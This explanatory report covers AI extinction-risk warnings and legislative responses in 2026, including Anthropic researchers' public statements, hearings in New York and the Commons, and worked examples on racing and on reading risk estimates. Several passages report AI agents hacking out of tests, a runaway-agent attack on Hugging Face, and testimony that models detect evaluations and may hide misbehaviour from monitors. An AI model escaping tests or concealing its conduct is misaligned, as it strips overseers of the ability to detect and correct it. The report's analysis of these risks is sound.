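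These reactions are weak evidence that the briefing changed minds. Kennedy had asked Altman's panel in 2023 to assume that AI might "kill all of us", and Warren had cited the extinction statement in 2024. Sanders needed no persuading either. He and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, a week after the briefing (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), but they had announced it on 3 September (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

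Much of the wider alarm in Congress was a reaction to events. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, most of them before Hinton arrived. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill in July that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Lieu had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, and was apparently the only sitting legislator anywhere to do so before ControlAI began its campaign.

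Little of this became law. Kennedy tried to speed his own shutdown bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. The Sanders and Casar bill would jail violators for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the bill was still in committee in both chambers after the November 2026 elections.

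The attendance suggests that the choice of host affects which lawmakers come. Hinton is far better known than anyone at ControlAI, but only one Republican came when Sanders hosted him. ControlAI's British supporters come from across the parties. García Martínez found that a legislator's background mattered more than party in her meetings, though she could observe this only among people who had agreed to meet her.

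### Whether the warning feeds a race

On the weekend before Sanders's briefing, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium on AI "because China will overlap us". WBOI's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a rush to regulate would lose the race and threaten every American. His answer suggests a more serious objection to ControlAI's method than the doubts about its figures. A campaigner who persuades officials that superintelligence could overpower any country may also persuade them that their own country must build it first.

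In a 2011 paper on information that can cause harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of danger an "attention hazard", in which merely drawing attention to an idea increases risk, even though the idea is already public. A government has many technologies it could fund, and experts who tell it that one of them would decide the fate of nations are also telling it which one to fund.

An official can understand the warning about AI and still want to race. When asked about pausing AI, JD Vance questioned whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if only their side stopped, according to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Steve Bannon, who shared a stage with Sanders at an event calling for curbs on AI, wanted to stop the exchange of chips and knowledge with China and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories, which would make an agreement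 with China harder to reach.

Campaigners reply that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control, so every government has a reason to agree on limits. This reply depends on how likely governments think the builder is to keep control, as an invented example shows. Two governments each decide whether to build superintelligence. If the builder keeps control, that government gains 50 points and its rival loses 50. If the builder loses control, everyone dies and both governments lose 1,000. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives one government's average result for two beliefs about the chance of keeping control.

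| What the governments do | 99% chance of control | 80% chance of control |
|---|---|---|
| It builds, its rival doesn't | +39.5 | −160 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −10 | −200 |
| Its rival builds, it doesn't | −59.5 | −240 |

Officials who believe in the 99 per cent do better by building, regardless of what the rival does. Both sides would therefore be tempted to break a treaty, even though both would be better off if neither built. At 80 per cent, a government does better to hold back if its rival does too, so a treaty could last if each side could check on the other. But if the rival is certain to build, building still looks slightly better than holding back. Vance was therefore asking the right question, and a campaigner needs to answer it with a way of verifying that China has stopped. The example favours racing, because it assumes that haste doesn't make anyone more likely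 to lose control.

The warning is that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and that its makers probably couldn't control it. An official who accepts only the first part has a reason to build it quickly. Miotti gives both parts in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and also argues that an American ban must come with international agreements and a policy of deterring anyone else from building superintelligence. The statement that ControlAI's British supporters signed is less careful, because a reader could take "would compromise national and global security" to mean that superintelligence is dangerous in an enemy's hands.

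Some evidence suggests that influential people in China share the fear. In April 2026 Sanders held a public discussion with Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and two Chinese experts, including Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. All four agreed that warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Xue advises his government but does not speak for it. He partly blamed tension between the United States and China for the weakness of international efforts.

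The harm a briefing could do also depends on who receives it. A member of the Scottish Parliament can't start a race to superintelligence, and American politicians were talking about beating China long before ControlAI reached Congress. The risk is greatest with the few officials who control large budgets for AI or national security, so a campaigner meeting one of them has the most reason to explain the problem of control before saying anything about power.

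## Anthropic researchers speak publicly of extinction, September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, hours after Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons, Anthropic researchers began to speak publicly about the danger of extinction from AI. They used much blunter language than the statement their chief executive had signed in 2023.

### What they wrote

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his posts, which accuse both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might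 kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and he didn't think the company was clearly on track to get one.

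Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In the same thread, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), he wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...", and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

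The next day Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had accused of the "loudest silence" in 2023, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) also quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He now has some power over that, because the committee he joined has the final say on releasing new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

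These statements cover different periods, and people soon confused them. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, whereas Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, summarised Hubinger's estimate as over 10 per cent "this decade", which is considerably more alarming than what Hubinger wrote.

### How much of it was new

They said very little about AI that was new. Amodei had signed the 2023 extinction statement, as Roll Call's *Experts say AI poses ‘extinction’ level of risk* (2023) noted, and his estimate of a 25 per cent chance of very bad outcomes was already public. Hubinger also presented his fears as consistent with Anthropic's official position. The company had written in its latest Risk Report that its present models pose little risk, and had said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was arriving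 faster than it had expected.

The estimate of 10 per cent was not unusual either. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, according to Nolan, the typical researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or similarly severe outcomes, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, though neither question set a ten-year limit. Fortune (2023) had already reported Christiano's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead. His sense of timing had changed, though, since Semafor describes him as having long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe.

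Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan also had a close precedent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that on 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki's wording is harder to understand than the unambiguous "kill all humans", and a legislator could read it as a remark about schedules.

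The newest claims were about the speakers' colleagues. Coxon claimed that executives soften their language for the press, and Marks that the most senior staff are the most worried. If both are right, the people who decide what a company says publicly are more worried than most of their employees. Both men gave only their own impressions, and Coxon hadn't been at Anthropic long. Axios reported that he left after four months, while paddo repeats a report that he joined only in July. Marks's agreement is therefore stronger evidence on this point than Coxon's original claim.

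Hubinger and Marks also kept their jobs, whereas earlier warnings of this kind had mostly come from people who were leaving. Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", used to lead a safety team at Anthropic but had joined METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could become dangerous, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express as *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*. Some reports count him as a third Anthropic researcher alongside Hubinger and Marks.

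The largest difference from earlier warnings was the size of the audience. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, over safety losing out to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million views. Coxon's first post had over 110 million within days and 169 million by 13 September. X counts a view each time a post is displayed, so one person can account for several, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) overstates the audience when it describes the posts as "seen by 100 million people".

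### Whose view was it?

Marks began by saying he was writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic, which tells readers that the company has not approved his words and need not stand by them. His job still matters because it explains how he knows what his colleagues think and why anyone should listen. Hubinger was less clear about whether he spoke for the company. He gave the 10 per cent as his personal estimate, but used "we" when writing about the belief that AI could kill everyone and about the missing plan. A legislator may fairly report that Anthropic's head of alignment science puts the risk above 10 per cent, but not that Anthropic does.

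Anthropic's own statements that week were much milder. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 10 September, a spokesperson said it would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities "in areas like cybersecurity and biology" and was interested in working with other companies on the pace of releases. In this statement, carried in The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied what Hubinger had written. Tests of biological knowledge mainly concern misuse, whereas Hubinger was worried about a superintelligence that nobody could control.

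Amodei addressed the subject himself on 13 September, a day after publishing an essay on slowing AI development. He told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He came close to endorsing the warning, but he gave no number and did not say which of Coxon's claims he rejected. Coxon had claimed, among other things, that Anthropic was not acting responsibly.

For five days, Anthropic employees said that AI might kill everyone while the company's spokespeople talked about safeguards. This can suit a company, which gets credit for tolerating frankness without having to defend what its staff say. It is less useful to legislators, who can't easily hold Anthropic to a sentence that Marks wrote on his own account, though they could ask the company whether it agrees with him.

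### Honesty, blunder or advertisement

People read the posts in four main ways. The most favourable is that insiders were at last saying in public what they had long said in private. Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they already hold once they see others doing so. The organisers of the 2023 statement had hoped a public list of names would have much the same effect. Hubinger and Marks fit this description. Axios reporters, who had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the two companies, also said these people had sounded increasingly spooked. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that it is correct, and the same reporters called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

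Joining a company may also make it harder to stay frank. A commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* wrote that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The OpenAI Foundation described him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He criticised OpenAI in his statement on the day he joined, which is a good start, but how frankly he speaks after a disputed decision to release a model will be better evidence of his independence.

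Others thought Hubinger had made a communications blunder. Axios explained that AI researchers can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as it would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving those odds before take-off. Cal Newport went further in a response titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "Threatened" is the wrong word because Hubinger wasn't demanding anything, but Newport's anger is understandable, since Hubinger works for a company that is helping to create the danger he described. Hubinger could have prevented some of the confusion by putting his remark about present models in the first post instead of a later one. But Amodei largely agreed with Coxon afterwards, which he would have been unlikely to do if the company had regarded the substance as a mistake.

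A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic was advertising. It was preparing to sell shares within weeks, and critics argued that frightening claims make its products look powerful and invite rules that favour large, established companies. Coxon's conduct fits poorly with this explanation. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. That shows he planned his publicity, as people leaving with a message often do, but not that Anthropic helped him.

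Hubinger and Marks remained employees, so Coxon's sacrifice doesn't clear them. But what they wrote would make an odd sales pitch. A company trying to impress investors might hint that its model was frighteningly powerful, but it would surely add that it knew how to control the model, and Hubinger wrote the opposite. Nolan points out that Anthropic must disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectus for its share offering. Hubinger's public admission would make it awkward for the company to leave out the problem of control.

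The last criticism was that Coxon had warned of a danger without proposing a remedy. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, that Coxon offered no proof, examples or legislation, and so was more likely to cause anxiety than change. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed no private information about what they did.

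Forlini is only partly right about the remedy, because Coxon's statements are too general for a legislator to draft a bill from but show roughly what he wanted. Coxon wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements on pace between American companies more viable, and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". According to the summary of his interview in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he said no company could safely build AI beyond human abilities without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

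The complaint about proof is stronger, though it applies more to some of Coxon's claims than to others. The best evidence for a claim about what AI researchers believe is confirmation from AI researchers, which Hubinger and Marks gave. The charge that the companies were acting irresponsibly needs evidence about their conduct, and Coxon gave none. He even told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. Marks at least cited something people could check, that models from several developers had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies.

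### What Congress did with it

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days. Most were Democrats. Reuters judged the reaction broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, because it included politicians who seldom speak about AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier argued that regulation would put America behind China, called the risk "scary as hell". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked for a special session of Congress.

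Their proposals had little in common. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency, certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored Ted Lieu's shutdown bill, warned that "we need AI to flourish". President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction but was worried about losing to China.

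The bill with the best prospects shows how a warning can change as legislators respond to it. Cruz was working on it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's majority leader, John Thune. He said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Coxon and Hubinger had written about losing control of a superintelligence. Soares argues that speakers who talk about bioweapons lead legislators to the wrong remedy, but here the speakers had named extinction and Cruz still spoke of biological threats. Klobuchar described the bill more broadly, saying she wanted companies to test their models with government experts.

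Frankness also put some people off. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". The same legislator supported a select committee, mainly so that it could learn about AI. One anonymous remark can't show how common this reaction is, but people who share it have little reason to dismiss a popular warning under their own names.

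By 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) had concluded in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Congress had no consensus, even though the heads of the AI companies suddenly seemed to agree on regulation. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, talked of a "partnership" with the companies. OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its leaders planned to spend some of them on a bill about data centres.

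### The posts and the Hugging Face attack

No poll seems to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after 8 September, so we can't tell from polls whether the posts changed public opinion. The surveys Lichtenberg cites are about data centres. In one by Reuters and Ipsos, 64 per cent of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. These figures suggest that Coxon reached people who already disliked the industry. In September, 68 per cent backed the Sanders and Casar proposal, but without an earlier figure for comparison, this doesn't show a change either.

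Lichtenberg also warns that the reaction may exaggerate how many people are persuaded. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for the process by which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as false ones, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

The effect on Congress is just as hard to isolate, mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. Coxon and Marks both used such incidents in their argument. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that week, but they asked about its runaway agents. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also connects Congress's interest to the cyber incidents. Several supposed responses to Coxon, including the Lieu and Moran bill and the plan by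 Sanders and Casar, came before he spoke publicly.

Three warnings from 2026 allow a rough comparison.

| Warning | Was the attack public? | Did it name extinction? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma's resignation, February | No | No, "the world is in peril" | About 1 million views |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Yes | No | Support from Anthropic and some legislators |
| Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, September | Yes | Yes | Over 100 million views, and calls for action from dozens in Congress |

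The attack alone doesn't explain the reaction in September, because the July letter came only days after the attack, had more than a thousand signatories and caused much less stir. This gives some support to the case for bluntness. But detailed reports on how the agents had behaved came out in August, and in the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI also announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Senators would have had ample reason for alarm even if Coxon had left quietly. To separate the effects, researchers would need to study legislators who knew about the attack and the new models but hadn't seen the posts, and there were probably few of them in Washington by mid-September.

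## Company representatives asked to put a number on the risk, October 2026

Hubinger and Marks spoke only for themselves in September, so legislators still did not know what their employer believed. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned representatives of four AI companies under oath. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked each of them to quantify the worst case, and none gave her a figure.

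### Who came to City Hall

The Council was considering ten AI bills that would, among other things, require outside checks on some systems before anyone used them in the city, ensure that a person could shut down a dangerous system, let people sue developers for harm, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* reported Menin's argument that companies that "can speak about the threats posed by their technology" and call for regulation could also answer to the city's residents.

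Meta confirmed in late September that it would take part in the hearing, but Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, as Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received a subpoena but sent nobody. It replied that it wanted to work with the city but wouldn't be at the hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

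Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, lists the representatives of the other four companies. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill, all of whom worked on policy. All four representatives appeared by video link. In 2023 the Senate had questioned Altman and Amodei themselves. A policy officer can say which laws her company would accept, but she is less likely to have her own estimate of the danger or permission to share one.

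### Menin's question and the replies

Menin began her questioning of the executives by asking how their companies "quantify the risk imposed by AI in the worst-case catastrophic scenario", according to Dugan, who covered the hearing for the Wall Street Journal.

KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Dwyer replied that she didn't know. She also didn't think it mattered "whether it's 1% or 10% or 20% chance that something catastrophic will go wrong", because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". She said companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter, and said that "the commitment to safety" did and that OpenAI had it.

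Cahill gave no figure either. He said he didn't have Meta's risk assessment framework to hand, according to Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026). This was a weaker answer than Dwyer's. A company that agrees to testify about the risks of AI can expect questions about how it measures them, and Cahill could at least have promised to send the document. Menin concluded that no company present could quantify the risk of "something cataclysmic happening", and called the answers "troubling at best".

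Her conclusion implies that Graham had no figure to give her, although Amodei and Hubinger, his colleagues at Anthropic, had made their estimates public. Graham could have told the Council that Anthropic has no official estimate but that its chief executive has a personal one. According to KSAT, he instead said that getting AI wrong has consequences "for individuals, institutions, public trust", words that could also describe harms far smaller than extinction.

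Two other questions would have been easier for a policy officer to answer. Menin asked whether the companies would accept legal responsibility if a model caused serious financial harm, injuries or deaths. According to Infobae, Dwyer replied that OpenAI takes its responsibility for safety very seriously, which didn't answer the question. Menin also raised a remark by Altman, published the day before, that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Dwyer said that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant small harms and Dwyer meant catastrophes, but Dwyer didn't say where OpenAI draws the line, which the Council would then need to know.

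Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, asked the companies a cleverer question: which guardrail they would resist most strongly, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). A witness doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to answer that, and councillors would learn from the answer which of their proposals would change what a company does.

### What the former employees said

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, told the Council that "on the current path" it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control to AI, "and it could end in human extinction". That puts the likelihood of losing control above 50 per cent, but he did not say how likely extinction was. He also said that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, he thought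 a "kill switch" might help in the short term but wanted the development of the most advanced models to slow down.

Alex Turner, who used to work on alignment at Google DeepMind, answered a question about competition with China by saying that "with reasonably high chance" American companies were building an adversary at home, a misaligned AI that might one day be more powerful than China. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, raised a danger distinct from misuse and loss of control. He argued that AI companies should not hold so much power because it could lead to authoritarian or oligarchic rule.

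Kokotajlo had testified to a Senate subcommittee five days earlier. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces his five-minute talk. He began with the companies' plan to automate AI research, and guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance it would happen by the end of 2028. He expected automated research to involve groups of AIs hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face. He said the people in charge would be like a company's board of directors, relying on the AIs' own explanations of what was going on.

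He gave three reasons why it would get harder to notice if these AIs were pursuing their own goals. The AIs increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow an AI's reasoning by reading the text it writes while working through a problem, but that text is becoming less informative. And AIs are getting so good at hacking that they might cover up the evidence. Kokotajlo asked for much more openness from the companies, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had just six days on OpenAI's premises. He also proposed cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development from around half to, say, 10 per cent.

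In this talk, Kokotajlo did not mention extinction or give a probability of catastrophe. He called the companies' plan "a recipe for disaster" and feared that people might not notice the problem until it was too late. Senators therefore had to guess how likely he thought disaster was, as councillors did with Dwyer. But they learned how it might happen, roughly when the danger might grow and what he would do about it. A witness can be fairly candid without giving a figure for the worst case if she explains these things.

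### The House of Commons, 13 October

Eight days after the New York hearing, the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade questioned representatives of the same four companies. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels, an hour apart. Kokotajlo appeared first, with the AI researcher Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards and Geoffrey Irving, who has elsewhere put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. The companies' representatives came next, followed by government officials.

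The committee then put the first panel's evidence to the companies, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This is a good way to question a company, because its representative has to respond to a specific claim by someone who has worked in the industry. Liam Byrne, the committee's chairman, said the former employees had warned MPs about "the catastrophic risks that lie ahead".

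OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that his company was not "racing to the bottom" on safety. As evidence, he cited its decision to scrap the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Too few refusals make misuse easier. Poor alignment is closer to the former employees' main worry, but Duff Gordon presented it as a fault that OpenAI had caught in one model.

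Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the company thought its deployed models were safe. He said the immediate risk was in cybersecurity, where the company's model Mythos was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month, and that AI might also help people make biological or chemical weapons. The same day the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said that biological weapons were the misuse of AI he took most seriously, but that it had not yet happened. Booth-Smith was therefore telling MPs about a danger that MI5 also took seriously. But he spoke about immediate risk and deployed models, and left out the future superintelligence that Hubinger had written about.

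| Witness | Where | Danger described | Likelihood given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | New York | loss of control, which could end in extinction | loss of control "more likely than not" on the current path |
| Turner | New York | misaligned AI as an adversary | "reasonably high chance" |
| Kokotajlo | US Senate | AIs that hide their misbehaviour | about 50% for automated AI research by the end of 2028, none for disaster |
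| Dwyer, OpenAI | New York | "something catastrophic" | "I don't know" |
| Graham, Anthropic | New York | harm to people, institutions and trust | none reported |
| Duff Gordon, OpenAI | Commons | a model with poor refusals and alignment | none reported |
| Booth-Smith, Anthropic | Commons | hacking, biological and chemical weapons | "possible" for the weapons |

The former employees talked mainly about AI escaping control, while Anthropic's Booth-Smith talked mainly about people misusing it. OpenAI's representatives are a partial exception, since Dwyer's rule was about human control. The company witnesses may have said more about loss of control than the news reports show, because reporters quoted only a few minutes of each session. The New York hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026).

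MPs got clearer answers when they asked about policy. Infobae reports that Booth-Smith wanted binding rules and that Duff Gordon wanted some binding rules, starting with a duty to report incidents. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was to work on standards, and Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to Britain's existing regulators. Neither would endorse binding rules. Byrne told Wired that he had meant to expose such differences. A legislator with ten minutes may learn more by asking "Would you support this law?" than by asking for a probability, because a policy officer knows her company's answer and evasion is easier to spot.

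### When the size of a risk doesn't matter

Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged. Hinton has said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and a policy officer who made up a figure under oath would have served the Council worse than one who admitted she had none. Dwyer's rule about training is also stricter than anything in California's SB 53.

She was also right that the exact figure sometimes makes no difference. Someone who smells gas should leave the house whether the chance of an explosion is 1 per cent or 20. Leaving is cheap and an explosion may be fatal, so even a much smaller chance would justify it. More generally, a precaution is worth taking if

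(reduction in the chance of harm) × (size of the harm) > cost of the precaution.

If a reporting rule costs 1 unit and a catastrophe would cost 10,000, the rule is worth adopting as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. People who put the total risk at 1, 10 and 20 per cent could all vote for it without settling their disagreement. Several of the Council's bills, such as the rewards for whistleblowers, were of this kind.

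The figure matters more when the remedy has serious drawbacks. Coxon wanted a slowdown, which could delay medical treatments or let a less careful country take the lead. A legislator might think these drawbacks are as bad as 2 extra percentage points of catastrophic risk, and that a slowdown would halve whatever risk there is. This legislator would vote against a slowdown at Dwyer's lowest figure, 1 per cent, because it would remove only half a point of risk, but would vote for it at her higher figures of 10 and 20 per cent, where it would remove five and ten points.

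Dwyer's answer also leaves unclear whether OpenAI meets her own standard. If a 1 per cent risk is not remotely acceptable, the acceptable level must be lower, and OpenAI has to judge whether the risk from its work is above or below that level. Dwyer could have reassured the Council by saying that it was below and explaining how OpenAI knew. If it was above, OpenAI was doing something she considered unacceptable. If the company didn't know, as her "I don't know" suggests, it couldn't tell whether it was meeting her standard, and councillors needed to know that far more than they needed a figure such as 7 per cent.

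Menin could have asked whether OpenAI had made the "extremely strong case" for the model it was training at the time, and who outside the company had checked that case. Duff Gordon's evidence to MPs shows why this would have been a fair question. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it found the model's alignment inadequate. This shows that OpenAI can't count on knowing before training how well aligned a model will be. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke Dwyer's rule, because a company may be able to control a badly aligned model by limiting what it can reach.

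Dwyer's follow-up deserved Menin's criticism more than her first answer did. A company can be wholly committed to safety and still face a high risk, as Hubinger believes Anthropic does. Legislators also can't weigh a company's commitment against the cost of a bill. In her defence, the Council was considering a right to sue AI developers, and a lawyer would probably have advised any of the four witnesses against putting a figure on the record. This explains the silence, but it also gives legislators a reason to seek estimates from people with no company to protect.

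### How to read a probability of catastrophe

Menin's question was hard to answer partly because it was vague. "Quantify" could refer to the likelihood of a catastrophe or to the number of deaths. "Worst-case" might mean extinction, or the worst that current models could do. She also gave no time period. She could have asked, "In your own view, what is the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2036 if companies carry on as they are?" That wording would have specified the event, the period and the condition, and made clear that she wanted a personal estimate rather than a company position.

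Any number a representative gave would be a degree of belief, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, as insurers count car accidents. A person who puts the chance at 10 per cent finds it about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. With ordinary forecasts, other people can check her record, since about a tenth of the things she calls 10 per cent likely should happen. Kokotajlo's 50 per cent forecast about automated research can become part of such a record in 2028, although one result can't show whether the figure was right. No such record is possible for extinction, which makes it hard to check whether her confidence is justified, so a legislator should ask what the estimate rests on and what evidence would change it.

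The period can make the same belief sound alarming or mild. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent over ten years, and that the risk is the same every year. If r is the yearly risk, humanity gets through all ten years with probability

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, so r ≈ 0.0105, or about 1 per cent a year.

One witness might say "1 per cent a year" and another "10 per cent this decade", and a reporter might call the second ten times as worried, although the two estimates are nearly the same. At 10 per cent a decade, the risk over thirty years is about 27 per cent. These conversions assume for convenience that the risk is the same every year. Hubinger, who gave a ten-year figure, thinks the risk from present models is low, so dividing his estimate by ten would overstate the risk next year and understate it later.

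Conditions cause even more confusion. Suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds superintelligence, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do, and no chance of this kind of catastrophe if they don't. The overall chance is

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

Three invented scientists, Anna, Ben and Clara, show what can happen when each of them gives a legislator one number.

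| Scientist | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Overall chance | What she or he tells the legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 20% | 10% | "20 per cent" |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 10% | "10 per cent" |
| Clara | 12.5% | 80% | 10% | "10 per cent" |

Anna and Ben agree completely, although Anna sounds twice as worried. Clara sounds as if she agrees with Ben only because she is confident that nobody will build superintelligence, which she believes would probably bring catastrophe. If a company announced that it was about to build it, Ben's estimate would rise to 20 per cent and Clara's to 80.

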